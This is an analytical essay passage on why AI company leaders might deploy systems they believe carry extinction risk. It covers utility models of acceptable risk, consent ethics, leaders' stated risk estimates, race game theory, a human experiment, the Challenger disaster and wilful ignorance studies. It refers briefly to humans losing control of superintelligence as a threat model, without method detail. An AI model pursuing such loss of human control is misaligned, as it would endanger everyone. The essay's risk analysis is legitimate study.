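in which *γ* is the curvature, a measure of aversion to risk, and $\bar{u}$ is a constant that makes life better than death. When *γ* is 1, utility is $\bar{u} + \log c$, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. This is the case behind the one-in-three gamble described earlier. The planner uses the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction along the way. When *γ* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total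 risk of 4%. When *γ* is 3, the planner stops at about 2%.

The answers differ so much because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2 and today's average consumption set to 1, an average American has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The possible gain is therefore at most 1 and the possible loss is 6, so even infinite wealth isn't worth a risk above one in seven.

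Jones says he made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off, and the results are very sensitive to them. A 2% annual risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the AI adds, so the planner stops at once under all three curvatures.

In a second version, the risk comes all at once, when people start using the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

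| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite consumption does. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both change how long people live. Extra years of life stay valuable even when extra consumption is worth almost nothing. If people live longer, caring more about the future can lead the planner to accept more risk, since later generations would live longer too. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if lives get longer, but lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if they don't.

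The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people. In the first version, with *γ* at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes ten times the American average is worth 69 years of her consumption, so she should accept an annual risk of only about 0.14% for an extra 10% of consumption. The heads of the largest AI companies are generally richer than that. If they have preferences like these and knowingly accept a risk of several per cent, they probably want something other than more consumption, such as longer lives, power or a place in history.

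### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% comes from a much larger gain in lifespan, from 40 remaining years to 1,400, and from counting every future year equally. Jones's formula for infinite consumption, with Bostrom's lifespans, *γ* at 2 and Jones's discount rate of 1% a year, gives a highest acceptable risk of about 72%. Without the discount, the result is 97% again. Bostrom and Jones disagree more about how much a year of life several centuries from now should count today than about AI.

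Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. In his analogy, humanity is the patient, who may die on the operating table but will probably die soon without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

In Bostrom's models, delaying an AI launch is worthwhile when safety improves fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. If safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting usually achieves little, so it is better to launch soon, or never if the risk is extremely high. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate.

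Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers can experiment on the finished system. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He also models tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. These tests help only if the decision-maker responds to the results, launching sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing.

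Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year slightly less than the one before, using a mild curvature of 0.26 from health economics. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

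Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he adds in a version posted online that other important factors would matter to anyone making an overall choice of timeline. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was blunter in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, where he headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026). The heading doesn't establish that Clark agrees with Bostrom, but at least one person who helps run an AI company knows a serious argument for accepting a large risk.

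### Risking other people's lives

An AI company that launches a dangerous system chooses for everyone else as well as itself, unlike the heart patient, who chooses only for herself. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who comes to a rising drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes and carry a 1% risk of killing them all. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

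People would give different answers if asked whether they accept the risk of launching an advanced AI. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Suppose a successful AI would give everyone 20 more years of life and a failed one would kill everyone. Someone with five years left gains life expectancy at any risk below 80%, but someone with 70 years left gains only if the risk is below about 22%. A launch at a risk of 50% would therefore help the first person and harm the second. Even if people gained on average, that would not mean the second person had agreed to the risk.

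Medical ethics deals with this by requiring informed consent. Häggström doubts that this rule can apply to whole societies, because no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. He instead asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. A planner like Jones's needs no such consent. As Jones points out, his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way, but many people think extinction is worse.

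The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a number he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

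*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore increase the danger. Suppose a selfish developer will deploy a system at any risk below 30%. She holds it back when the risk is 50%. If safety researchers then lower the risk to 25%, she deploys it, and the risk to everyone else rises from zero to 25%.

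### What leaders of AI companies have said

Many of the people who run or advise AI companies have described the danger in public, sometimes with a numerical estimate. Häggström cites Altman's "lights out" remark and Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports the statements from 2025 and 2026.

| Speaker | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
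| Sam Altman | June 2015 | "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| Sam Altman | 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | A 10% to 25% risk of catastrophe |
| Sam Altman | November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% for human extinction within the next decade |

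In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios. Other technology executives have been dismissive. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, answered "more hysterical".

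These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Things could go "really, really badly" without human extinction, and only Hubinger's estimate has a deadline. That deadline also weakens the part of Grace's argument that relied on the harm being decades away, because an executive who expects a catastrophe within ten years must count her own death and her children's among the losses.

### What their carrying on reveals

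Häggström considers ignorance an "untenable" explanation of the leaders' behaviour, given how often they have spoken about the risk. Some critics go further and say the leaders' actions show that they prefer a little more money, power and status to much more safety for everyone, themselves included.

Häggström's own explanations are more varied. He suggests that leaders think somebody else would build the technology anyway, believe humanity is better off if their company gets there first, share a macho "we can handle it" culture, and respond to commercial incentives. Only the commercial incentives clearly involve accepting a danger to others for private gain. A leader who is sure her company can handle the danger may be wrong about how large it is. Leaders who talk about extinction can still underestimate the risk, as Decision-maker One did.

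Critics also can't draw their inference from a stated p(doom), because it is usually an estimate for the world as a whole, whereas a company's choice depends on how much its own participation changes that risk. For example, Amodei could truthfully say that the risk is 25% whether he thought it would rise to 26% or fall to 24% if Anthropic stopped. If he thought it would rise, because less careful companies would take Anthropic's place, then by his estimate continuing would save 80 million lives on average, and he could choose to continue without being selfish. If he thought it would fall, then by his estimate continuing would cause 80 million deaths on average.

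There are reasons to doubt leaders' belief that their participation helps. Häggström describes how OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. These companies can't all be the most careful developer, and the belief is convenient for people who want to build AI anyway. But some leaders may hold it sincerely, and they may be mistaken about the risk rather than accepting it.

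Leaders also may not mean the numbers literally. Axios reports that inside an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Amodei's 25% means only that he is very worried, it can't be used to calculate how much he values other people's lives.

Some people suspect that the warnings are marketing. Many dismissed Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or deliberate fear-mongering before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, which could value the company at $2 trillion. But if talk of extinction were good for business, more of the largest technology companies would probably encourage it. Altman's tone also became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, which is hard to explain if he was exaggerating the danger to attract investors. He may have changed his mind, or had more to lose by alarming people.

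Even a leader who believes her own risk estimate and knows that her company adds to the danger may be neither ignorant nor selfish. In Jones's second model, with *γ* at 2 or 3, a 25% risk of extinction is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but barely acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. If she expects AI to cure most diseases, she could accept that risk on everyone's behalf. Häggström's complaint would still apply, because nobody asked the people whose lives she was risking.

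The inference is weakest for people whose job is to reduce the risk. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and says the company has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Someone who feared extinction and thought his research could help prevent it might well take that job. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, joined Anthropic's board and its safety committee. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and his seat gives him a chance to argue against building it that way.

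## The view that competition pushes informed decision-makers to deploy

Decision-makers One and Two each chose as if nobody else were building a similar system. Most AI developers have rivals, and a developer that expects a rival to deploy anyway prevents little harm by holding back.

Suppose a rival will definitely deploy a system with a 20% risk of disaster, and deploying a second system would raise the risk to only 22%. As before, a disaster is a loss of 90 and success is a gain of 10, but two deployers would split the gain equally. A developer that holds back expects to lose 18. If it also deploys, it expects to lose 19.8 from disaster and gain 3.9 from success, a net loss of 15.9. It therefore deploys, even though it would have held back at a 20% risk if alone. This developer knows the danger and would much prefer that nobody deployed.

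The argument depends on the rival going ahead regardless of what the developer does. If the rival is going ahead only because it expects the developer to, both might be able to stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs, so both inform and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

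An AI race could resemble either game. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. The first to finish gains *W* if the AI is safe, and the other loses the same amount. With probability *p* the AI is unsafe and both get the payoff of doom, *D*, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI affects the payoffs. If neither builds, both get zero.

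Let *W* be 10 and *D* be −90. At a 5% risk of doom, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B holds back (5 instead of 0) or builds (−4.5 instead of −14). B is in the same position, so both build, although both would prefer that neither did.

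At a 20% risk, the payoffs are different.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now A does best by copying B, which makes this a stag hunt. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start building.

The game changes at the point where building alone stops being worthwhile. Building alone pays only when

$$p < \frac{W}{W+|D|}$$

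This is the deployment threshold from earlier, with *W* as the gain and |*D*| as the loss. A developer whose rival has stopped faces the same choice as a developer with no rival, so the two thresholds are equal. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, it becomes one at 1%. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped.

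These payoffs count only each developer's own gains and losses. Decision-maker Two would lose only 10 in a disaster, so its threshold is 50%, and two rivals like it are in a prisoner's dilemma at a 20% risk. Two rivals like Decision-maker One would each lose 90 but think the risk is 2%, so they also believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they build. If both learn that the risk is really 20%, they are in a stag hunt and can stop, as long as each trusts the other to stop too.

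A leader who calls for a joint slowdown could be in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, she would stop once she could verify that her rival had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, she would keep building even then, unless an agreement with penalties deterred her.

The results depend on how much a developer minds losing the race. If losing does a developer no harm, perhaps because a rival's safe AI would cure everyone's diseases, both developers prefer racing to a mutual pause at any risk below about 5%. In that case they accept the risk for the benefits of AI, not because competition traps them.

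They also depend on the assumption that a second AI adds no danger. If each AI separately had a 20% chance of causing doom, A would expect to lose 32.4 if both built and 26 if only B did. With these payoffs, A should hold back whatever B does if the risk per system is above about 11%. So people who argue that someone else will build it anyway need to explain why their system would replace the rival's danger rather than add to it.

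### Racing out of fear

Even above the crossover, neither developer gains by stopping alone while the other builds. Let *r* be the probability that B will build, as A estimates it. In the original version of the model, A does better by building when

$$r > 1 - \frac{(1-p)W}{p|D|}$$

At a 12% risk of doom, A builds if it sees more than a 19% chance that B will. That threshold rises to 56% at a 20% risk and 89% at a 50% risk. A slight suspicion that B will build is therefore enough to start a race when the risk is just above the crossover, but not when both sides think doom is likely. The threshold also depends on how much A would lose if B won. If that loss were 50 instead of 10, the threshold at a 20% risk would fall from 56% to 29%.

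An informed developer may also build because it thinks its rival is uninformed. Suppose A has learned that the risk is 20% but thinks B still believes it is 2%. A expects B to build, so A builds too, and expects to lose 18 instead of 26. Warning A privately does not stop it from building in this case. Both developers have to hear the warning, and each has to know that the other believes it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that countries may find it hard to reassure each other because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into racing.

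One rival may also be ahead of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that can either pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Both pause if both consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if neither does. Both racing is most likely when the states are almost level. Between these extremes, the states may face a stag hunt, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. In another intermediate case, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because a careful leader is easier to overtake. Trust doesn't help there, since the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

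### Grace's objection to the arms race

Katja Grace has argued for years that AI isn't clearly an arms race, meaning that going faster isn't clearly in a builder's own interest. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she compares three simple games. Each player has ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. In an arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other player has. In a "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anybody builds. In a "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the game plays out as an arms race.

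| Payoff to a player | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

A player should always build in the arms race, never build in the suicide race, and copy the other player in the safety-or-suicide race. With these payoffs, the arms race becomes a stag hunt, where each player does best by copying the other, once the chance of destruction passes 45%. Above 90%, a player does better not to build even if the other does. The first threshold is high because a player gains as much by taking a rival's wealth as it would lose by going extinct, and the second is high because building costs little compared with what a player loses if a rival wins. Grace says she made up the numbers, and that her point is only that an arms race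 isn't the obvious model.

In a suicide race, where building AI is bad for whoever builds it, stopping may not take much coordination. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, and that this requires no treaty, because people know that eating it isn't in their interest. Good information about the risk of AI could likewise be enough to stop people from building it. Anyone still building would be making a mistake, so the explanation would again be that decision-makers don't know about the risk or don't believe it.

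Grace's friends reply that racing may be worthwhile even if the chance of survival is slim, because the whole future depends on who wins and a rival might have worse values or ignore safety research. She responds with a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely than the player to use a safe AI badly. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. In the model the player should still do so, though most people would probably race. Half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's AI, and this is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

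This example depends on the rival using the safety research, and Grace accepts that her models probably aren't very good. Still, they suggest that someone who wants a good outcome can't assume that winning is the way to get it. She also notes that countries have hardly pursued human cloning or genetic engineering, even though both might make them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to hold back.

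In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answers the common objection that companies obviously are racing by distinguishing what people do from what is in their interest. Champions could play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. She also imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do this isn't a good enough reason to join in. Grace says this matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

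The image makes holding back look easier than it is. A country that stops building AI is still exposed to everyone else's AI, whereas a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in another city's horse. People's interests also depend on what they want, so Grace could be right about most people's interests but wrong about some people's. For example, if winning would add the 1,360 years in Bostrom's example, two people with 40 years left would both prefer racing to a mutual pause at any risk below about 94%, even if losing the race killed them.

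### Knowing more about rivals

Knowing about the danger could help developers stop, but they may be less likely to stop if they also know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

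In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain how the result depends on enmity, *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead in capability by *Δ* and has chosen safety *s*. The second team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which is then its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

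$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% risk of disaster if *e* is 1, and a 40% risk if *e* is 0.5. A close race is more dangerous because the leader chooses less safety when its lead is smaller. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams can also increase the danger. Bova and colleagues analyse an earlier proposal that teams pledge to give away part of any very large profits, which makes losing less bad. If *e* is 1 and every team pledges half its winnings to causes that all of them value as highly as winning, this has the same effect as lowering *e* to 0.5.

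Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with *e* at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 50% if they know nobody's capability and 67% in both other conditions. When all capabilities are public, a team that is narrowly behind knows how much safety it would have to give up to win, whereas a team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would be enough.

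The teams always know how their safety level affects the chance of disaster, so the result applies only to what they know about their rivals. It is not a reason to hide evidence that a system is dangerous.

Openness about capabilities may even help in a longer race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety, both face a shared disaster. The firms race when the risk of disaster, the speed of safety progress and their current earnings are all low, and pace themselves when these are high. In between, they may do either. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In Armstrong's model each team chooses only once, whereas these firms can presumably respond when they see a rival speeding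 up.

### People in a small technology race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled how uncertainty and information can encourage risky deployment in technology races between countries. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) cite this model among many others in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, their study of how people behave. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338.

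Participants competed in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, Safe development moved a company forward one step and Unsafe development 1.5 steps. Two companies that both chose Safe earned one unit each, and two that both chose Unsafe earned two each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared it.

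A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants had to pass a comprehension test and could see their current risk in every round, so ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for their choices. Before the race, they also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, as a measure of their willingness to take risks.

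Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that participants would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time. The participants' choice of gamble didn't predict their choices in the race either.

In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, 64% of choices were Unsafe. The difference is barely statistically significant and disappears in analyses that account for nationality, age and sex. About 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum.

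The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe end with 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins outright, and its risk of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%, so its expected payoff is about 99 units. But if both companies always choose Unsafe, each has an expected payoff of only about 7 units.

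The claim in the title that falling behind drives unsafe development comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned. When both companies had just chosen Safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that left out each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate changed sign, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

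There is better evidence that participants responded to their opponents' choices. Participants who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But in the preregistered model, the estimates for the opponent's choice and for falling behind both narrowly missed statistical significance. Each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the race, so these patterns may not be causal.

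Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people take more risks than they would have taken alone. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment is more useful as a warning against inferring that a developer likes risk from how it behaves in a race. Participants' choices in a single gamble, a rough measure of their attitude to risk, didn't predict who chose Unsafe.

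### What one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much harm one developer could prevent by slowing down alone. In the model, three developers know the hazard and choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. When they race, each uses 50%, and they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

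If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their spending from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This prevents only 27% as much harm as the common rule would. Developers would also slow to the common pace if they published every finding immediately, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, they publish late and keep some findings private.

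Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that developers would spend 50%. These figures illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts.

Developers in the model race partly to win a commercial prize and partly because each ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the others. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes these causes. Its share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Most of the extra risk then comes from the gap between private and social loss, which led Decision-maker Two to deploy even without a rival.

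## The view that organisations filter or avoid the information

Decision-makers One and Two each have a single estimate of the risk, but people in the same organisation often have different estimates. An engineer may think a system is dangerous, her manager may have heard that it has a few problems, and the director who approves the launch may have read a summary that doesn't mention them. Whether the company knew about the danger then depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

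Staff may lose, delay or soften a warning to the director without meaning to keep it from her. Clearer reporting lines can reduce this filtering. But if the director could easily find out and prefers not to, she is avoiding the information, and she may also keep the new reporting lines from reaching her.

### Three pictures of firms that break rules

In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three pictures of firms that break rules. In one, firms are amoral calculators, which break a rule when it pays. If a safety test costs $1 million and skipping it carries a 5% chance of a $10 million fine, an amoral calculator skips the test because the expected fine is only $500,000.

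Firms that are political citizens generally obey the law but break rules they consider unreasonable. Organisationally incompetent firms intend to obey the law but fail because managers misjudge risks, don't supervise their staff or have no system for telling people what the law requires.

Kagan and Scholz thought that an inspector should act like a police officer towards a calculating firm, which breaks rules when it expects to profit, like a politician towards a firm that disputes the rule, and like a consultant towards an incompetent firm. Each description fits only some firms, so an inspector who relies on one will often choose the wrong approach. Heavy fines may make a well-meaning firm hide its problems, while free advice won't change what a calculating firm does.

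Any of these explanations could apply when an AI developer launches a model despite its testers' doubts. Its executives may have decided that the gain is worth the risk, may think the tests are too strict, or may never have heard about the doubts. Two explanations can also apply at once. If a firm spends heavily on finding customers and almost nothing on finding faults, its incompetence results partly from its own spending choices.

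### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In the cold, rubber O-rings in one of the booster rockets had failed to seal a joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers talked among themselves and overruled their engineers. NASA launched at about 36°F (2°C).

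In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules. NASA's procedures allowed the waivers that looked like violations to outsiders. Vaughan had set out to test whether the launch was an amoral calculation by managers who knew about a fault and launched anyway because they were behind schedule, and she had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules.

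Vaughan found that for years engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and decided that the risk was acceptable, and then the shuttle flew. They first found O-ring damage after a flight in 1981, although the designers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the rings. Because the shuttle had come back safely, engineers came to treat some damage as normal, and they compared each new case with the last one instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

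The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised the same reasoning. When gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

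The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch were weak evidence about who was right. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was $0.99^{24}$, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. These chances are close enough that the safe flights should hardly have moved anybody from one estimate to the other.

Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", where the way an organisation divides its work hides information from people inside it. Senior officials saw short summaries of what specialists had studied for months. The NASA officials with the final say over the launch didn't hear about the previous evening's argument.

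One objection to Vaughan's reading is that the engineers warned the managers directly, so filtering can't explain why the managers went ahead. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, which sounds much more like calculation. The engineer Roger Boisjoly also wrote in July 1985 that a failed joint could cost lives, so the damage had not become normal to him. The philosopher Robert Allinson has argued that Vaughan's account treats a choice by particular people who had heard the warning as something a culture did.

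Vaughan answers that the same engineers had accepted the risk on earlier flights, and that everyone followed NASA's usual rules on the evening before the launch. Those rules gave little weight to worries that engineers couldn't support with numbers. This explains well why the managers weren't persuaded. It's a weaker defence against the charge that they took a calculated risk, because they could grant themselves waivers and so could have taken one without breaking any rules.

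In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat the Challenger disaster as a warning for AI. They argue that people often mistake such disasters for freak accidents, when somebody knew about the hazards beforehand and organisations failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. They also cite Boeing, which defended a new system on its 737 MAX-8 by pointing to the system's record on a military aircraft, although the two versions differed in important ways. The preconditions they list, such as permanent rush work and a culture of "no bad news", are common in the technology industry. Companies there are therefore likely to filter out information about hazards, but these preconditions don't show which AI risks have been filtered out.

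### Paying not to know

People also avoid information when no organisation filters it for them. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed this with an experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. Their choice also determined how much a stranger got. In the basic version, participants knew that the stranger would get $1 from A and $5 from B, and 74% chose B.

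In another version, the stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be unchanged or reversed. Participants could click a button to find out which, free of charge.

| | Payoffs if interests conflict (participant, stranger) | Payoffs if interests agree (participant, stranger) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

About 44% of participants didn't click. Among those whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, 38% chose B. These participants faced the same payoffs as those in the basic version but were about half as likely to be generous.

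Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Suppose a participant values each of the stranger's dollars at *w* times one of her own. If she knows that their interests conflict, she chooses B when

$$5 + 5w > 6 + w$$

which means that *w* is above one quarter. If she doesn't look, the stranger gets $3 on average whatever she does, so she takes A and her total is $6 + 3w$. If she looks and *w* is above one quarter, she chooses B when their interests conflict and A when they agree, which gives an average of

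$$\frac{(5+5w)+(6+5w)}{2} = 5.5 + 5w$$

This is larger than $6 + 3w$ whenever *w* is above one quarter. So participants who would give up the dollar if they knew should want to know, and the others have no reason to mind knowing. Many participants seem to have wanted the extra dollar and a reason not to feel bad about it.

Later studies support the main finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 56 results from experiments of this kind, with more than 6,500 participants. When people could avoid the information, 40% did so on average, and people acted altruistically about 16 percentage points less often than when experimenters gave it to them. Those who chose to look were more generous than people who got the information without asking, which suggests that the more selfish participants chose not to look.

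Not everyone who leaves information unread is looking for an excuse. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Zachary Grossman found much less ignorance when participants had to choose it actively than when it was the default. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), Christine Exley and Judd Kessler removed the motive of protecting one's image and found that much of the avoidance remained. Some participants were probably inattentive or confused. Similarly, an executive who hasn't opened a report may just be busy.

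Wilful ignorance has features of both One (missing information) and Two (accepted risk). The participant who doesn't click doesn't know whether she is hurting the stranger, because she prefers not to know. She differs from Two because she might well behave better if somebody told her the truth, and from One because she won't ask. Not asking also lets people stay hopeful, which may account for some of the optimism among leaders of AI laboratories.

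Participants in these experiments had a few dollars at stake, and nobody could later punish them for what they had learned. Organisations have a further reason to avoid information, because a report can become evidence against them in court. They can also usually stay ignorant by doing nothing, since someone has to decide to test a system or ask a lawyer about it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning, but investigators have published an unusually detailed record of who knew what about it. The government used the scheme to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If they couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

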